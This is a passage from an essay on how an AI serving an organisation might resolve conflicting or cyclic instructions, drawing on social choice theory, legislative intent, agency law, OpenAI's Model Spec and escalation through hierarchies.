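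The AI also has less information than it would with an individual. The professor with three contracts could consider which of their preferences was weakest, but Pettit accepts that groups of the kind he describes make only yes-or-no judgments, without degrees of belief or desire, and usually only on matters connected with their purpose. The minutes may record that the committee found there was demand, but not how confident the committee was. This is another reason for the AI to ask the committee what to revise.

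### Choosing the premises

Treating the conditions as the premises seems natural in the launch case because the company's policy makes the decision depend on them. In other cases the result is hard to accept. Pettit considers three judges who must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge thinks the evidence was inadmissible, another thinks the confession was forced, and the third rejects both grounds. Each ground fails 2–1, so under a premise-based procedure the judges deny the retrial, although two of them believe the law requires one.

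Pettit agrees that this would be implausible and suggests three ways for the court to avoid it. It could treat the majority for a retrial as more compelling than the votes on the grounds, and revise one of those votes. It could vote on a single question, whether there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. Or, since refusing a deserved retrial is the worse error, it could dismiss a ground only if all the judges reject it. A court could adopt the second or third rule in advance. But if it picks one after seeing the votes, the judges are using their view of the right result to decide what counts as a premise, when the premises were supposed to determine the result.

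An AI could make a dangerous mistake by relying on an organisation's votes on the separate reasons for a decision. Suppose a company's policy is to withdraw a product if its battery might catch fire or its casing might give off toxic fumes. One of three safety reviewers fears a fire, another fears fumes, and the third fears neither. They vote 2–1 to withdraw the product, although neither danger has majority support. An AI that took the votes on the two dangers as premises would report that the company had found no ground for withdrawal, and would ask the reviewers to reconsider a sensible decision.

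The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who identified the problem in courts, do not think one procedure is always right. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) observe that it may be logically impossible for a group to make its reasons consistent with its outcome. According to *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025), the two scholars give more weight to the votes on reasons when a group is trying to establish the truth, and to the vote on the outcome when it is combining preferences. They also suggest that a court could vote on which procedure to use.

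Product launches involve both facts and preferences, so this distinction would not settle every case. But a company could choose a procedure for each of its committees before anyone knew which result the procedure would favour. If the company has not done this, an AI that labels some decisions as premises partly chooses the outcome.

### How later courts treat a divided Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court provides some evidence of how people treat a body that reaches a decision without agreeing on its reasons. Its judges publish their reasoning, and later courts have to work out what each decision commits them to. *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949) established that a resident of Washington, DC, can sue people from Maryland in federal court. Five judges supported this result but disagreed about why the law allowed it.

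*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines Supreme Court cases in which most of the judges backed a rationale for the decision, but for different underlying reasons, none of which had majority support. According to the paper, later courts would give those reasons as much authority as the rationale if they treated the Supreme Court as a single rational agent. They would give the rationale more authority if they looked only to what most of the judges supported.

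The researchers found five decisions with this structure in an existing catalogue of 146, which came from a search covering 1946 to 2010. They also had OpenAI's o3 model search public databases for others and checked its results by hand, which brought the total to 16. They dropped two because their citation database did not yet cover the later rulings that cited them. For the remaining 14, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify each later citation as positive, negative or neutral. They then left out the neutral citations and compared the average treatment of the rationale with that of each underlying reason.

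Later courts treated the rationale more favourably than the reason in the leading opinion in nine cases and less favourably in three, with two ties. The median difference was only 0.034 on the study's scale. A statistical test that considered the size of the differences gave a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but a test that counted only their direction gave 0.073. Courts treated the rationale more favourably than the reason in the rival opinion in eleven cases and less favourably in two, with one tie. They treated it more favourably than both reasons in only seven of the 14 cases.

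*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* concludes that courts do not treat the Supreme Court as having a mind of its own. The result is suggestive at most, because the sample is small and the main difference is slight. It also has a simpler explanation. Rich and Knowlton note that the Supreme Court has dealt with cases in which no set of reasons has a majority. Later courts can treat such a decision as standing for the specific statements that a majority clearly agreed with. A court that followed this rule would favour the majority's rationale whether or not it thought that groups have minds.

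The study also does not test conflicts like the launch committee's, in which a majority supported each condition. Its cases are closer to the retrial and the product withdrawal. They suggest that an AI should not present a reason for a decision as the company's own when only some of the people who voted for the decision accepted that reason.

Unlike courts, most groups need a single position to act on, which also limits the comparison between courts and companies. Rich and Knowlton argue that a court can preserve its votes on reasons alongside its vote on the outcome, because later courts can use both. In *R. v. Parranto*, for example, nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada produced four sets of reasons, three of which supported the same outcome. Other groups may not keep a record of how their members reasoned, and some courts do not publish such a record. Italian courts, for instance,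 leave the judges' disagreements out of the final decision. An AI that could see only a committee's final decisions might never discover that the members' reasons supported the opposite conclusion.

The catalogue of 146 decisions is also relevant to Pettit's claim that groups must be consistent to be effective. According to the precedent study, legal scholars find such decisions confusing as precedents, which supports Pettit. But the Supreme Court has issued many of them and litigants still know who won, so inconsistency appears to make the Court harder to follow without making it ineffective.

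### What consistency costs the members

Pettit accepts that a group must sometimes override its members to be consistent, and at the worker-owned company this would mean overriding all of them. Roth (2014) argues in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* that keeping the group consistent can also make its members act inconsistently. If the launch committee follows its votes on the conditions, Member B will have to help sell a product that B believes nobody wants.

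Members might accept this because they want the group to keep its word, or because they benefit from it. Roth points out that this explanation weakens the case for a group mind. Pettit's argument depends on a difference between what the group intends and what its members intend. If each member intends to keep the group consistent, their own intentions explain what it does.

Other critics question the argument's starting points. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, denies that results about voting show that group agency is more than the agency of individuals, and challenges the idea that every kind of agent must be rational. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, dispute the conditions that List and Pettit place on group judgments, and study how members deliberate.

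An AI often doesn't need to settle this dispute. If the members of the launch committee want the company to follow its policy, the AI has a reason to tell them that they are about to break it, whether or not the company has a mind. The dispute matters when the members no longer want consistency. The worker-owners might support a rule about safety spending until they learn that it will cost them a pay rise. The AI could then appeal only to the company's own need for consistency, and Flanagan's position allows for a group to act without being consistent. The AI would have a better case if it could point to some harm, such as a loss to a supplier who has already bought parts for the launch.

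Pettit also thinks that when an organisation's position conflicts with a member's own, the member decides whether to act on the organisation's behalf. So even on his account, an AI that reminds members of a commitment should expect that some may refuse to carry it out.

### Cycles and departmental conflicts

The release committee, whose votes form a circle, poses a different problem for this view. None of its three preferences is a reason for another, so the committee has no premises to fall back on. If the AI treated any two of the votes as fixed, they would imply the opposite of the third:

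| Votes treated as fixed | Option that comes out on top |
|---|---|
| Ship over delay; delay over cut | Ship |
| Delay over cut; cut over ship | Delay |
| Cut over ship; ship over delay | Cut |

Giving priority to earlier commitments would not help, because the outcome would then depend on the order of the votes. The committee cannot act on all three votes, so Pettit's argument still gives the AI a reason to report the cycle, but no way to choose among the votes.

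The company's other commitments might help the AI. If the company has a policy of never releasing a full product without a security review, the committee cannot ship now. That leaves delay and cut, and the committee prefers delay. The AI could cite the policy without taking a side.

The same approach could help with the 500 support tickets. The instructions from Support, Legal and Finance do not show which one the company should drop. But if the company has promised its customers that a person checks every reply, it cannot drop Legal's instruction without breaking that promise. The AI could report this to the three heads, who would still have to choose between hiring more reviewers and leaving tickets unanswered.

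## The view that only authorised decisions count

The heads of Support, Legal and Finance may have no right to choose between hiring more reviewers and leaving tickets unanswered, because each has authority over only part of the problem. Perhaps only the chief executive has authority over all of it. The second view therefore holds that a company's wishes are only the decisions that the right people have made in the right way, and that an AI should refer a conflict between two such decisions to whoever has authority over both.

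### Whether a legislature has intentions

Courts have long carried out the instructions of collective bodies. When a statute is vague, many judges ask what the legislature intended, much as an assistant might ask what its user meant. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) that this question has no answer. If the legislators' preferences form a majority cycle, a majority preferred some other option to the statute that passed, so the statute shows only where the voting stopped, not what the majority wanted. Shepsle called legislative intent an "internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had already concluded in 1989 that collective decisions are probably meaningless, because nobody can be sure that they are more than products of the voting procedure.

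If Shepsle is right, an AI that asks what a company really wants is looking for something that doesn't exist. But Lupia and McCubbins, in *Lost in Translation* (2005), reply that his argument reads far more into Arrow's theorem than Arrow proved. Arrow needed only one troublesome combination of rankings for each voting method, and it could be an absurd one, in which all the legislators most prefer a policy that would have them tortured. The theorem doesn't show how often such combinations arise, so it cannot support Shepsle's claim that incoherence will "often" leave a group without a best option. It also doesn't show that disagreement alone is enough to produce a cycle.

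Shepsle also drew on work from the 1970s by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield, which showed that when options differ in several ways, a series of majority votes can produce almost any outcome. Lupia and McCubbins object that these results assume voters who always know the consequences of their actions and have unlimited resources for changing the law. In practice, reopening a decision takes time and effort, and members may be unsure that the alternative would be better. A decision that stands for years is then some evidence that no majority minds it enough to change it. An AI could treat a long-standing company policy as similar evidence, though the evidence is weak if nobody has noticed that the policy conflicts with another.

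Defenders of legislative intent have mostly argued that voting cycles are unlikely or do little harm. In *Arrow's Theorem and Legislative Intent* (Campbell Law Review, 2024), Nevin Johnson thinks they missed a more basic mistake in the sceptics' argument, which confuses preferences with intentions. Someone who has signed a lease intends to live in the flat, even if they would now prefer another. Likewise, a committee that has voted to ship intends to ship, even if a majority would rather cut.

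However, Johnson thinks the defenders dismissed Arrow too quickly. When a statute doesn't cover a case, some judges ask what the legislature would have decided if it had considered the matter. Johnson argues that Arrow's theorem undermines the most popular versions of this test, although the test can be rebuilt to take account of it.

This concession is important for coherence-based correction, which also depends on what the principal *would* want. If the release committee has voted to ship, the AI can report that decision with confidence. But it can't predict what the committee would choose after learning about the cycle, because that depends on how it would conduct the next vote.

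### Intentions that belong to an office

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that Congress has few if any intentions, but for a different reason, which does not apply to companies. On Doerfler's account, a group can share an intention without anyone adding up what its members want. If a company's general counsel intends to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle it, even if nobody else there has heard of the suit. This is because the company's members share an intention to leave legal strategy to the general counsel. Members of Congress have no similar understanding that a bill's main sponsors speak for them. They also have no way to reconcile what a committee meant by its draft with what the members who wrote later amendments meant. They share little more than an intention to enact the text.

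So a company can have intentions, but it has them through particular offices. An AI that needs to know what the company intends about a lawsuit should ask the general counsel rather than survey the other managers. The same structure can also give a company conflicting intentions. If the company has left safeguards to Legal and headcount to Finance, it intends both to have every reply approved and to employ only three reviewers. Delegation explains why it has both intentions, but does not settle which one should take priority.

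Doerfler also considers how to read the text of a body that has no shared intentions. A US law requires the president to stop using the armed forces in a conflict within sixty days unless, among other exceptions, Congress "has declared war". Everyone takes this to mean a declaration made since the fighting began, although the words would also cover the 1941 declaration against Japan. Readers can reach this interpretation only by thinking about what the law is for. Doerfler recommends that they imagine a single author who wrote the text for the public, and rely on background information that both legislators and citizens can be expected to know.

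An AI could read company policies in this way. It would read "no more than three reviewers" as any informed employee would, and would not rely on a remark in a private chat that the other departments never saw. But imagining a single author helps less when two policies conflict, because a sensible author would not have written both, and the texts don't show which one that author would have left out.

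Other scholars still defend the idea that a legislature has intentions of its own. In *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, Tan (2024) supports the theory that a legislature intends whatever a large enough share of its members intend. In *Rethinking Legislative Intent*, Pojanowski (2025) reviews related work by Stephanie Collins and Tan, and warns lawyers not to reject legislative intent on the basis of "oversimple philosophy about social groups".

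The second view can be correct even if these scholars are right, because a decision may be valid without being consistent with other decisions. A legislature that keeps reversing itself, for example, still makes law each time. Flanagan's *Collective Mental Action* (2025) develops this idea for legislatures. Constitutions usually state how many votes a bill needs, but not who controls which texts come to a vote. The US Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules. Flanagan therefore follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in tracing a vote's authority to the legislators' preferences about procedure. But Flanagan argues that Bratman's version requires too much consistency from a legislature and in effect gives each legislator a veto. Flanagan would let the majority's preferences prevail and call the result a collective "will", which needs less consistency than an intention.

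Pettit would regard two conflicting policies as a failure by the company. On Flanagan's approach, both can be good decisions, and an AI has no reason to think either is a mistake. The AI still has a practical problem, because it can't carry out both.

### Whom a human agent obeys

Human agents have had this problem for centuries, and the law has rules for it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, requires an agent to follow all lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. The company is the only principal, and department heads can instruct its agents because the company has designated them to do so.

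The *Restatement* reserves the word "coprincipals" for two or more people who appoint the same agent to act for them in the same matter. For example, two sisters who jointly own a house might hire one agent to sell it. If one sister tells the agent to accept an offer and the other says to refuse it, the agent owes obedience to both but cannot obey both. The rule on coprincipals does not rank them, so the agent has no general right to prefer the sister who owns more of the house or who phoned last. The agent has a duty to make reasonable efforts to pass on information that a principal would want, unless this would breach a superior duty to someone else. In most cases the agent should therefore tell both sisters about the conflict and wait, unless they agreed at the start that either could decide alone.

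Waiting is also safer under the *Restatement*'s definition of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants at the time it acts. An agent who has seen only one instruction can reasonably rely on it. Once the agent has seen a conflicting instruction of equal standing, it is much harder to say that the principal wants the first one followed. An AI that reads every department's messages will be able to claim ignorance of a conflict less often than a human employee would.

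Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, a lawyer who works for an organisation represents the organisation itself, which acts through its "duly authorized constituents". The client is the company, and the chief executive is one of the people through whom it acts. According to the commentary on the rule, lawyers must ordinarily accept these people's decisions even when they doubt that the decisions are wise. Also under the commentary, decisions about policy and operations are outside the lawyer's role, even when they involve serious risk.

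The lawyer's duty changes when someone in the organisation is breaking a legal obligation to it, or breaking the law in a way the organisation might be held responsible for, and in either case substantial injury is likely. The lawyer must then do what the organisation's best interest requires. This normally means referring the matter to a higher authority and, if necessary, to the highest, usually the board. In some cases the lawyer may first ask the person to reconsider.

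Rule 1.13 would not oblige a lawyer to go to the board about the 500 tickets, because an unrealistic limit on reviewers breaks no law and seems unlikely to do substantial injury. If a regulator required human approval of every reply, and the head of Finance insisted on a limit that made this impossible, the rule might well apply. This suggests that an AI should be slow to go above the people who instruct it. But while a lawyer can usually carry out an instruction they disagree with, an AI can't carry out instructions that are impossible to follow together. It has to tell somebody, and the people who gave the instructions are the natural ones to tell first.

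### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* applies the idea of authority directly to AI. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are:

- *Root.* Fixed rules from OpenAI that nobody can override in a conversation, most of them prohibitions.
- *System.* Rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or the type of user.
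- *Developer.* Instructions from the business or programmer who builds an application on the model.
- *User.* Instructions from the person who uses the application.
- *Guideline.* Default behaviour that a developer or user can change without saying so explicitly, as when a request for a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

Quoted text, web pages and the results of the model's tools have no authority unless an instruction with authority gives them some. A company could easily overlook this rule. If the head of Finance sets the limit on reviewers in an email, and the AI finds the email while searching the company's inbox, the limit is only information. It becomes an instruction if the developer has told the AI to follow the policies it finds there. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record one relaxation, also from October 2025, that lets a model treat a tool's output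 as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or purpose of a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has superseded, or that look like mistakes, and follows the rest. If one of the remaining instructions is impossible, it should say so openly and carry out the others where it can.

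A later message supersedes an earlier one of equal rank if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating earlier messages as still relevant. The exception is a conflict between two root-level principles, which rank highest. The model should then default to doing nothing, because it can usually comply with two prohibitions that way. Doing nothing would not satisfy three department heads if one of them wants 500 tickets answered.

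Until September 2025, OpenAI gave the level of instructions now called root the same authority as the system level. It then ranked root above system, so root instructions now prevail when the two conflict. A company could likewise rank its departments before any conflict arises.

OpenAI's stated reasons for this arrangement resemble the second view. In its March 2026 account of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

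OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it includes an updated chain of command within a new section on faithfulness to human intent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

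A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version is close to the second view. It warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and directs the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". The model may still point out consequences that the user has overlooked. In a company, an AI following this passage could tell the chief executive that the limit on reviewers looks unworkable, but it could not ignore the limit on the grounds that the chief executive would probably lift it if asked.

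The *Model Spec* does not rank the members of an organisation who all instruct a model as users. Whoever sets up the AI has to rank them in a developer-level instruction, such as "Security has the final say on releases; refer other conflicts to the chief operating officer." Without such an instruction, messages from Support, Legal and Finance have equal authority, and a later message overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it.

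### Referring a conflict upwards

Most organisations have a better method for settling disagreements between equals, which is escalation. The AI refers the conflict to someone with authority over all the parties, usually their lowest-ranking common superior. Suppose Support and Legal report to the chief operating officer, and the chief operating officer and Finance both report to the chief executive. The chief operating officer can settle a conflict between Support and Legal, but the conflict over the 500 tickets also involves Finance, so it has to go to the chief executive.

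Choosing the lowest common superior keeps decisions near the people who know the facts and saves time for those at the top. But a conflict's importance does not determine how far up it goes. Because of where Finance sits in the organisation, the chief executive has to consider whether to hire four more reviewers, while the chief operating officer could settle a much more expensive dispute between Support and Legal.

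An AI that serves several departments may also have to escalate more conflicts than a human employee would. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer and company director, proposed in 1916 that each employee should take orders from only one superior. In a company that follows this principle, managers discover most conflicts between departments before they reach the staff. A shared AI takes orders from all the departments it serves, so conflicts that managers used to work out between themselves now reach it as instructions it can't carry out.

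Fayol also suggested that two employees in different branches could deal with each other directly, without involving the top of the hierarchy, as long as their superiors had approved the arrangement and the two of them could agree. An AI could follow the same practice by telling the three heads about the conflict and giving them a day to settle it. If the head of Finance agrees to pay for seven reviewers, the conflict is over and nobody has exceeded their authority. The AI needs to involve the chief executive only if the heads still disagree.

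While it waits for the chief executive to answer, the AI could hold back the replies that nobody has approved, since the company can send a late reply but can't withdraw a wrong one that a customer has read. Support's instruction would then go unfulfilled until the answer comes. The longer that takes, the more the temporary arrangement becomes the company's real policy, so the AI should state in its report what it is doing in the meantime and when the delay will start to matter.

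Escalation also resolves the release committee's cyclic preferences, because the chief executive can pick an option. This makes the chief executive a dictator in Arrow's sense for that one decision. A defender of the second view can accept this, because the committee got its power from the chief executive or the board.

### Deciding by the order of events

An AI that doesn't escalate might decide by the order in which it received its instructions. Suppose each head on the release committee separately tells the AI to prepare the option they prefer. If the AI follows the latest instruction, each head has good reason to wait until just before the deadline or to keep repeating theirs. The AI would then be rewarding persistence while appearing to follow a neutral rule.

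The "latest prevails" rule has a different fault when the committee's three votes form a cycle. Suppose the committee prefers ship to delay in March, delay to cut in April, and cut to ship in May. None of these votes reverses another, so the AI can conclude from the rule that the May vote stands, but not which earlier vote to drop. Delay ranks first if it drops the March vote, and cut ranks first if it drops the April vote.

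The AI could extend the rule by always dropping the oldest vote. Or the committee could avoid the contradiction by holding only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. The result then depends on whether members vote for their preferred option in each round or consider in the first round what will happen in the second.

| First vote | Two votes, members do not look ahead | Two votes, members look ahead | Three votes, AI drops the oldest |
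|---|---|---|---|
| Ship against delay | Cut | Delay | Delay |
| Delay against cut | Ship | Cut | Cut |
| Cut against ship | Delay | Ship | Ship |

The option left out of the first vote always wins when members do not look ahead, but a different option wins when they do. In the first row, the head of Sales can see that ship would lose to cut in the second round, while delay would beat it. Sales likes cut least, so it votes for delay in the first round even though it prefers ship. Security also votes for delay, which then beats cut. By the same reasoning, cut wins in the second row and ship in the third. These happen to be the results the AI would reach by dropping the oldest of three sincere votes.

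Every option still wins at least once in each column. The agenda-setter can therefore still choose the result when members look ahead, but has to know whether they will. This gives some support to Mashaw's complaint that a collective decision may be a product of its procedure.

A defender of the second view can answer that the procedure gives the decision its authority. If the company's rules say that the chair sets the agenda and the last winner is final, the AI should prepare whichever option wins, just as a referee accepts the result of a knockout tournament without asking whether a different draw would have produced another champion. This answer works only if somebody with authority chose the order. When three emails arrive in an order that nobody planned, an AI that relies on their time stamps is making the decision itself, by a rule that the company never adopted.

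### Why no organisation chart is neutral

Escalation may have this problem too, even though it relies on a person's judgment rather than on the order of events. In *The Impossibility of a Neutral Hierarchy* (1989), the political scientists Thomas Hammond and Paul Thomas argued that it is generally impossible to design a hierarchy whose structure makes no difference to what the organisation decides. The way an organisation groups its staff determines which options they compare at the lower levels, and so which reach the top.

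The release decision can show how this happens. Suppose two of the three heads report to the chief operating officer and the third reports to the chief executive. Each head recommends their own favourite. The chief operating officer passes up whichever of the two recommendations they prefer, and the chief executive chooses between that and the third. The chief operating officer wants to limit costs and risk, and ranks cut first, delay second and ship last. The chief executive wants the full product soon, and ranks ship first, delay second and cut last.

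| Heads under the chief operating officer | Option passed up | Option it faces | Chief executive's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and Security | Delay | Cut | Delay |
| Sales and Finance | Cut | Delay | Delay |
| Security and Finance | Cut | Ship | Ship |

Moving the head of Sales from one superior to the other can change the company's decision, even though the five people have the same opinions in every row and both superiors have consistent rankings. The chief executive most wants to ship, but never receives that option in the first two rows because the chief operating officer has already rejected it.

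The chief executive could avoid this by asking to see every option. That would be easy in this small case, and the company would ship. But a hierarchy exists so that its top managers don't have to review everything, and a chief executive who reopened every decision made below would not need a chief operating officer.

An AI that escalates conflicts becomes part of this structure because it decides whether to present a dispute as one between two departments or three, which determines who receives it. If the AI first reports a clash between Sales and Security, the chief operating officer may settle it before anyone mentions Finance's option. The AI can reduce its influence by identifying everyone involved before it escalates, and by including the options that lower levels have rejected. This gives the chief executive little extra to read and, in the first two rows, would make shipping an option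 again. These steps can't make the company's structure neutral, because the company still has to decide which conflicts the chief operating officer may settle without the chief executive.

A defender of the second view can accept all of this, because the view requires only that the right person decides, and the board is entitled to choose a structure that favours caution or speed. But Hammond and Thomas's argument does show that an AI which escalates is not leaving the outcome to the organisation's prior wishes. The structure helps to determine the outcome, and the people who designed it probably did not have this decision in mind.

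### Equals with no superior

Sometimes the parties have no common superior. Two founders may each own half of a company, or two firms may share an AI for a joint project. The AI then has nobody else to escalate to, because the only people with authority are the ones who disagree.

Two American cases about business partners show how courts have handled this. In *National Biscuit Company v. Stroud* (1959), two equal partners ran a grocery shop in North Carolina. One of them told the bread supplier that he would not be responsible for any more deliveries, but the other kept ordering bread. The court held that the objecting partner had to pay, because buying bread was an ordinary part of the business and one partner out of two was not the majority needed to stop it.

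In *Summers v. Dooley* (1971), two equal partners ran a rubbish collection business in Idaho. One hired an extra worker despite the other's refusal. The court held that the partner who hired the worker could not recover the cost from the partnership, because business differences had to be decided by a majority and there wasn't one.

The first case favoured the partner who wanted to spend money, and the second favoured the partner who did not. One way to reconcile them is to say that a tie leaves things as they are, so the partner who wants a change loses. The grocery shop already bought bread, and the rubbish business had managed with two people. An AI with two equal principals could adopt the same default, continuing with what they have already agreed and beginning nothing new until both consent.

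The default is easy to apply but favours whoever is content with the present arrangement. If two founders disagree about whether to ship a product or delay it, leaving things as they are means a delay, so the founder who wants to delay can succeed by refusing to discuss it. The present arrangement can also be unclear. If the founders had agreed on a launch date months ago, one of them could argue that shipping is the existing plan and that a delay would be the change.

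Founders can prevent such disputes by agreeing on a tie-break in advance, such as a casting vote, an arbitrator, or separate areas in which each has the final say. If they have not, a court may eventually impose a resolution. In 2015 a Delaware court ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two founders could no longer run it together. An AI could not have ended that deadlock by choosing the better argument, since neither founder had given it the authority to decide. It could have kept existing work going and told both founders which decisions needed their joint consent.

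## The view that the AI should weigh the members' interests

TransPerfect's two founders each stood to gain or lose from every decision they disputed. An AI that knew how much could have looked for the option that served the two of them best. On the third view, an AI should do this for any organisation. The members are, on this view, the AI's real principals, and the organisation's instructions are only a rough record of what they want.

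Votes and orders are a rough record of members' interests because they leave out how much each member cares. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses a choice between two outcomes for five children. In one, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer the first outcome, so a majority vote would choose it.

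The same kind of difference can exist within a single instruction without being stated. Legal told the support AI to have a person approve every reply, but Legal may care a great deal about refund disputes and hardly at all about password resets. An AI that knew this could send the 240 riskiest replies to the three reviewers and answer the other 260 tickets by itself. It would then follow Support's and Finance's instructions in full and break Legal's only on the tickets Legal cares least about.

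### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave this view its mathematical basis in 1955. His theorem is about lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, because people's choices among them show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose the head of Security would be equally happy with a guarantee of the reduced product or a gamble with a 60% chance of a delay and a 40% chance of shipping now. If a delay has a utility of 10 for Security and shipping now has a utility of 0, the reduced product has a utility of 6.

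Harsanyi assumed three things:

- *Individual rationality.* Each member prefers the lottery with the higher average utility for that member.
- *Group rationality.* The group's preferences among lotteries also fit some set of utilities in this way.
- *Pareto indifference.* If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. For each member and for the group, the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. The group's utility can be halfway in every such case only if it is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

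The three assumptions allow a zero or negative weight. Making all the weights positive requires a further assumption, that the group prefers any option that some members prefer and none opposes. Even then, as Peitler and Schlag point out, the theorem does not identify the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds impartiality between the members as a separate condition.

Group rationality is the assumption that critics have most reason to question. James Buchanan would reject it, because he denied that a group needs a consistent ranking. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it ignores fairness. If two equally deserving people want something that only one can have, a weighted sum with equal weights rates a coin toss no higher than giving it to one of them. A defender can answer Buchanan by applying the assumption to the AI instead of the group. The AI has to follow some policy, and a policy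 based on a circular ranking of options could leave every member worse off.

### Adding up the committee's interests

In the weighted-sum model of Yang and colleagues, the AI chooses the permitted action *a* with the highest value of

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*),

where *U*₁(*a*) is the action's utility for the first user and *w*₁ is that user's weight. Two hard limits determine which actions are permitted. The AI may not serve a lower-ranking user at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one, and it may not reveal private information to anyone without clearance. No total is large enough to justify breaking these limits. If company policy forbids a full release without a security review, the AI removes shipping from the list before it adds anything up.

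Suppose there is no such policy, and the heads on the release committee have these utilities:

| | Ship | Delay | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Finance | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Total with Sales counted twice | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| Total with Security counted twice | 15 | 24 | 22 |

These utilities match the rankings that produced the committee's majority cycle, but the totals are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. Cut wins with equal weights, ship wins if Sales counts twice, and delay wins if Security counts twice. Ship already overtakes cut once the weight on Sales passes 1.1, and delay overtakes cut once the weight on Security passes 1.5. Whoever sets the weights can therefore choose the outcome, much as the person who set the agenda could when the committee voted.

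A method that used only the rankings would not have produced a winner. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the collective ranking that disagrees least with the members' own rankings, counting every member and every pair of options. The ranking ship, delay, cut has four disagreements, because one member prefers delay to ship, one prefers cut to delay, and two prefer cut to ship. Delay, cut, ship also has four, as does cut, ship, delay, and the other three rankings have five each. When three options form a cycle, Kemeny's rule in effect overturns the narrowest majority, but here all the majorities are 2–1, so three rankings tie. The one-point lead for cut in the table comes entirely from the strengths of the heads' preferences, so the AI has to measure those strengths accurately.

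### Learning what several people want

The AI will probably have to estimate the members' utilities, because nobody is likely to specify them. Researchers model this problem for a single person as an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows at first. The AI learns about the goal from what the human does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different goals. The AI tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each person tries to maximise their own.

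In one version, the people and the AI take turns to pull one of several levers. Each lever has a fixed payoff for each person, but the AI sees only who pulled which lever. If there is only one person, and they always pull their best lever, the AI can copy them. With several people, Fickinger and colleagues proved that an AI which watches for a while and then settles on a lever may settle on a bad one. A person who always pulls their favourite lever never reveals their second choice, or how much they care. An AI that watched the release committee would see only that one head chose to ship, one to delay and one to cut.

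Much of the later progress has been on the single-person game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled it to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning methods for a repeated version. Both assume one human whose goal the AI shares.

Two other papers study conflicting goals. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) computes the strategy with the highest total payoff for principals who discount the future at different rates, as Finance and Security might. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a set of possible trade-offs from teachers who want different things. On a simulated control task, the best compromise in its set scored 4,886 on a measure of the teachers' joint welfare, compared with 3,313 for a rival method. *LEMUR* does not determine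 which trade-off is fair, but a company could use such a system to show its managers the available compromises and let them choose.

### Comparing one person's ten with another's

A person's choices among lotteries show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, but only relative to their other preferences, so the choices do not show whether Security's 10 is a stronger preference than Sales's 10. If the AI doubled all of Security's utilities, they would still describe the same choices, but the committee's best option would change from cut to delay. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that such comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's theorem through the weights.

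An AI that wants a compromise has to make these comparisons. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) argues that every theory of compromise needs them, and proposes a common measure based on the share of alternatives that a person ranks below an option. Its rule picks the option under which the worst-off person does best by that measure. The rule would not help the release committee, because each of the three options is somebody's last choice, so all three would tie.

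Peitler and Schlag instead put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for their best, and add up the results. The committee's utilities already follow this pattern, but on a scale of 0 to 10. In the lever game, Fickinger and colleagues assumed that each person's utilities add up to the same total. The heads' utilities add up to 14 for Sales, 16 for Security and 15 for Finance. If the AI divides each head's figures by that head's total and adds up the results, ship scores 1.048, cut 1.042 and delay 0.911, so ship wins. Both methods treat the heads equally but lead to different choices.

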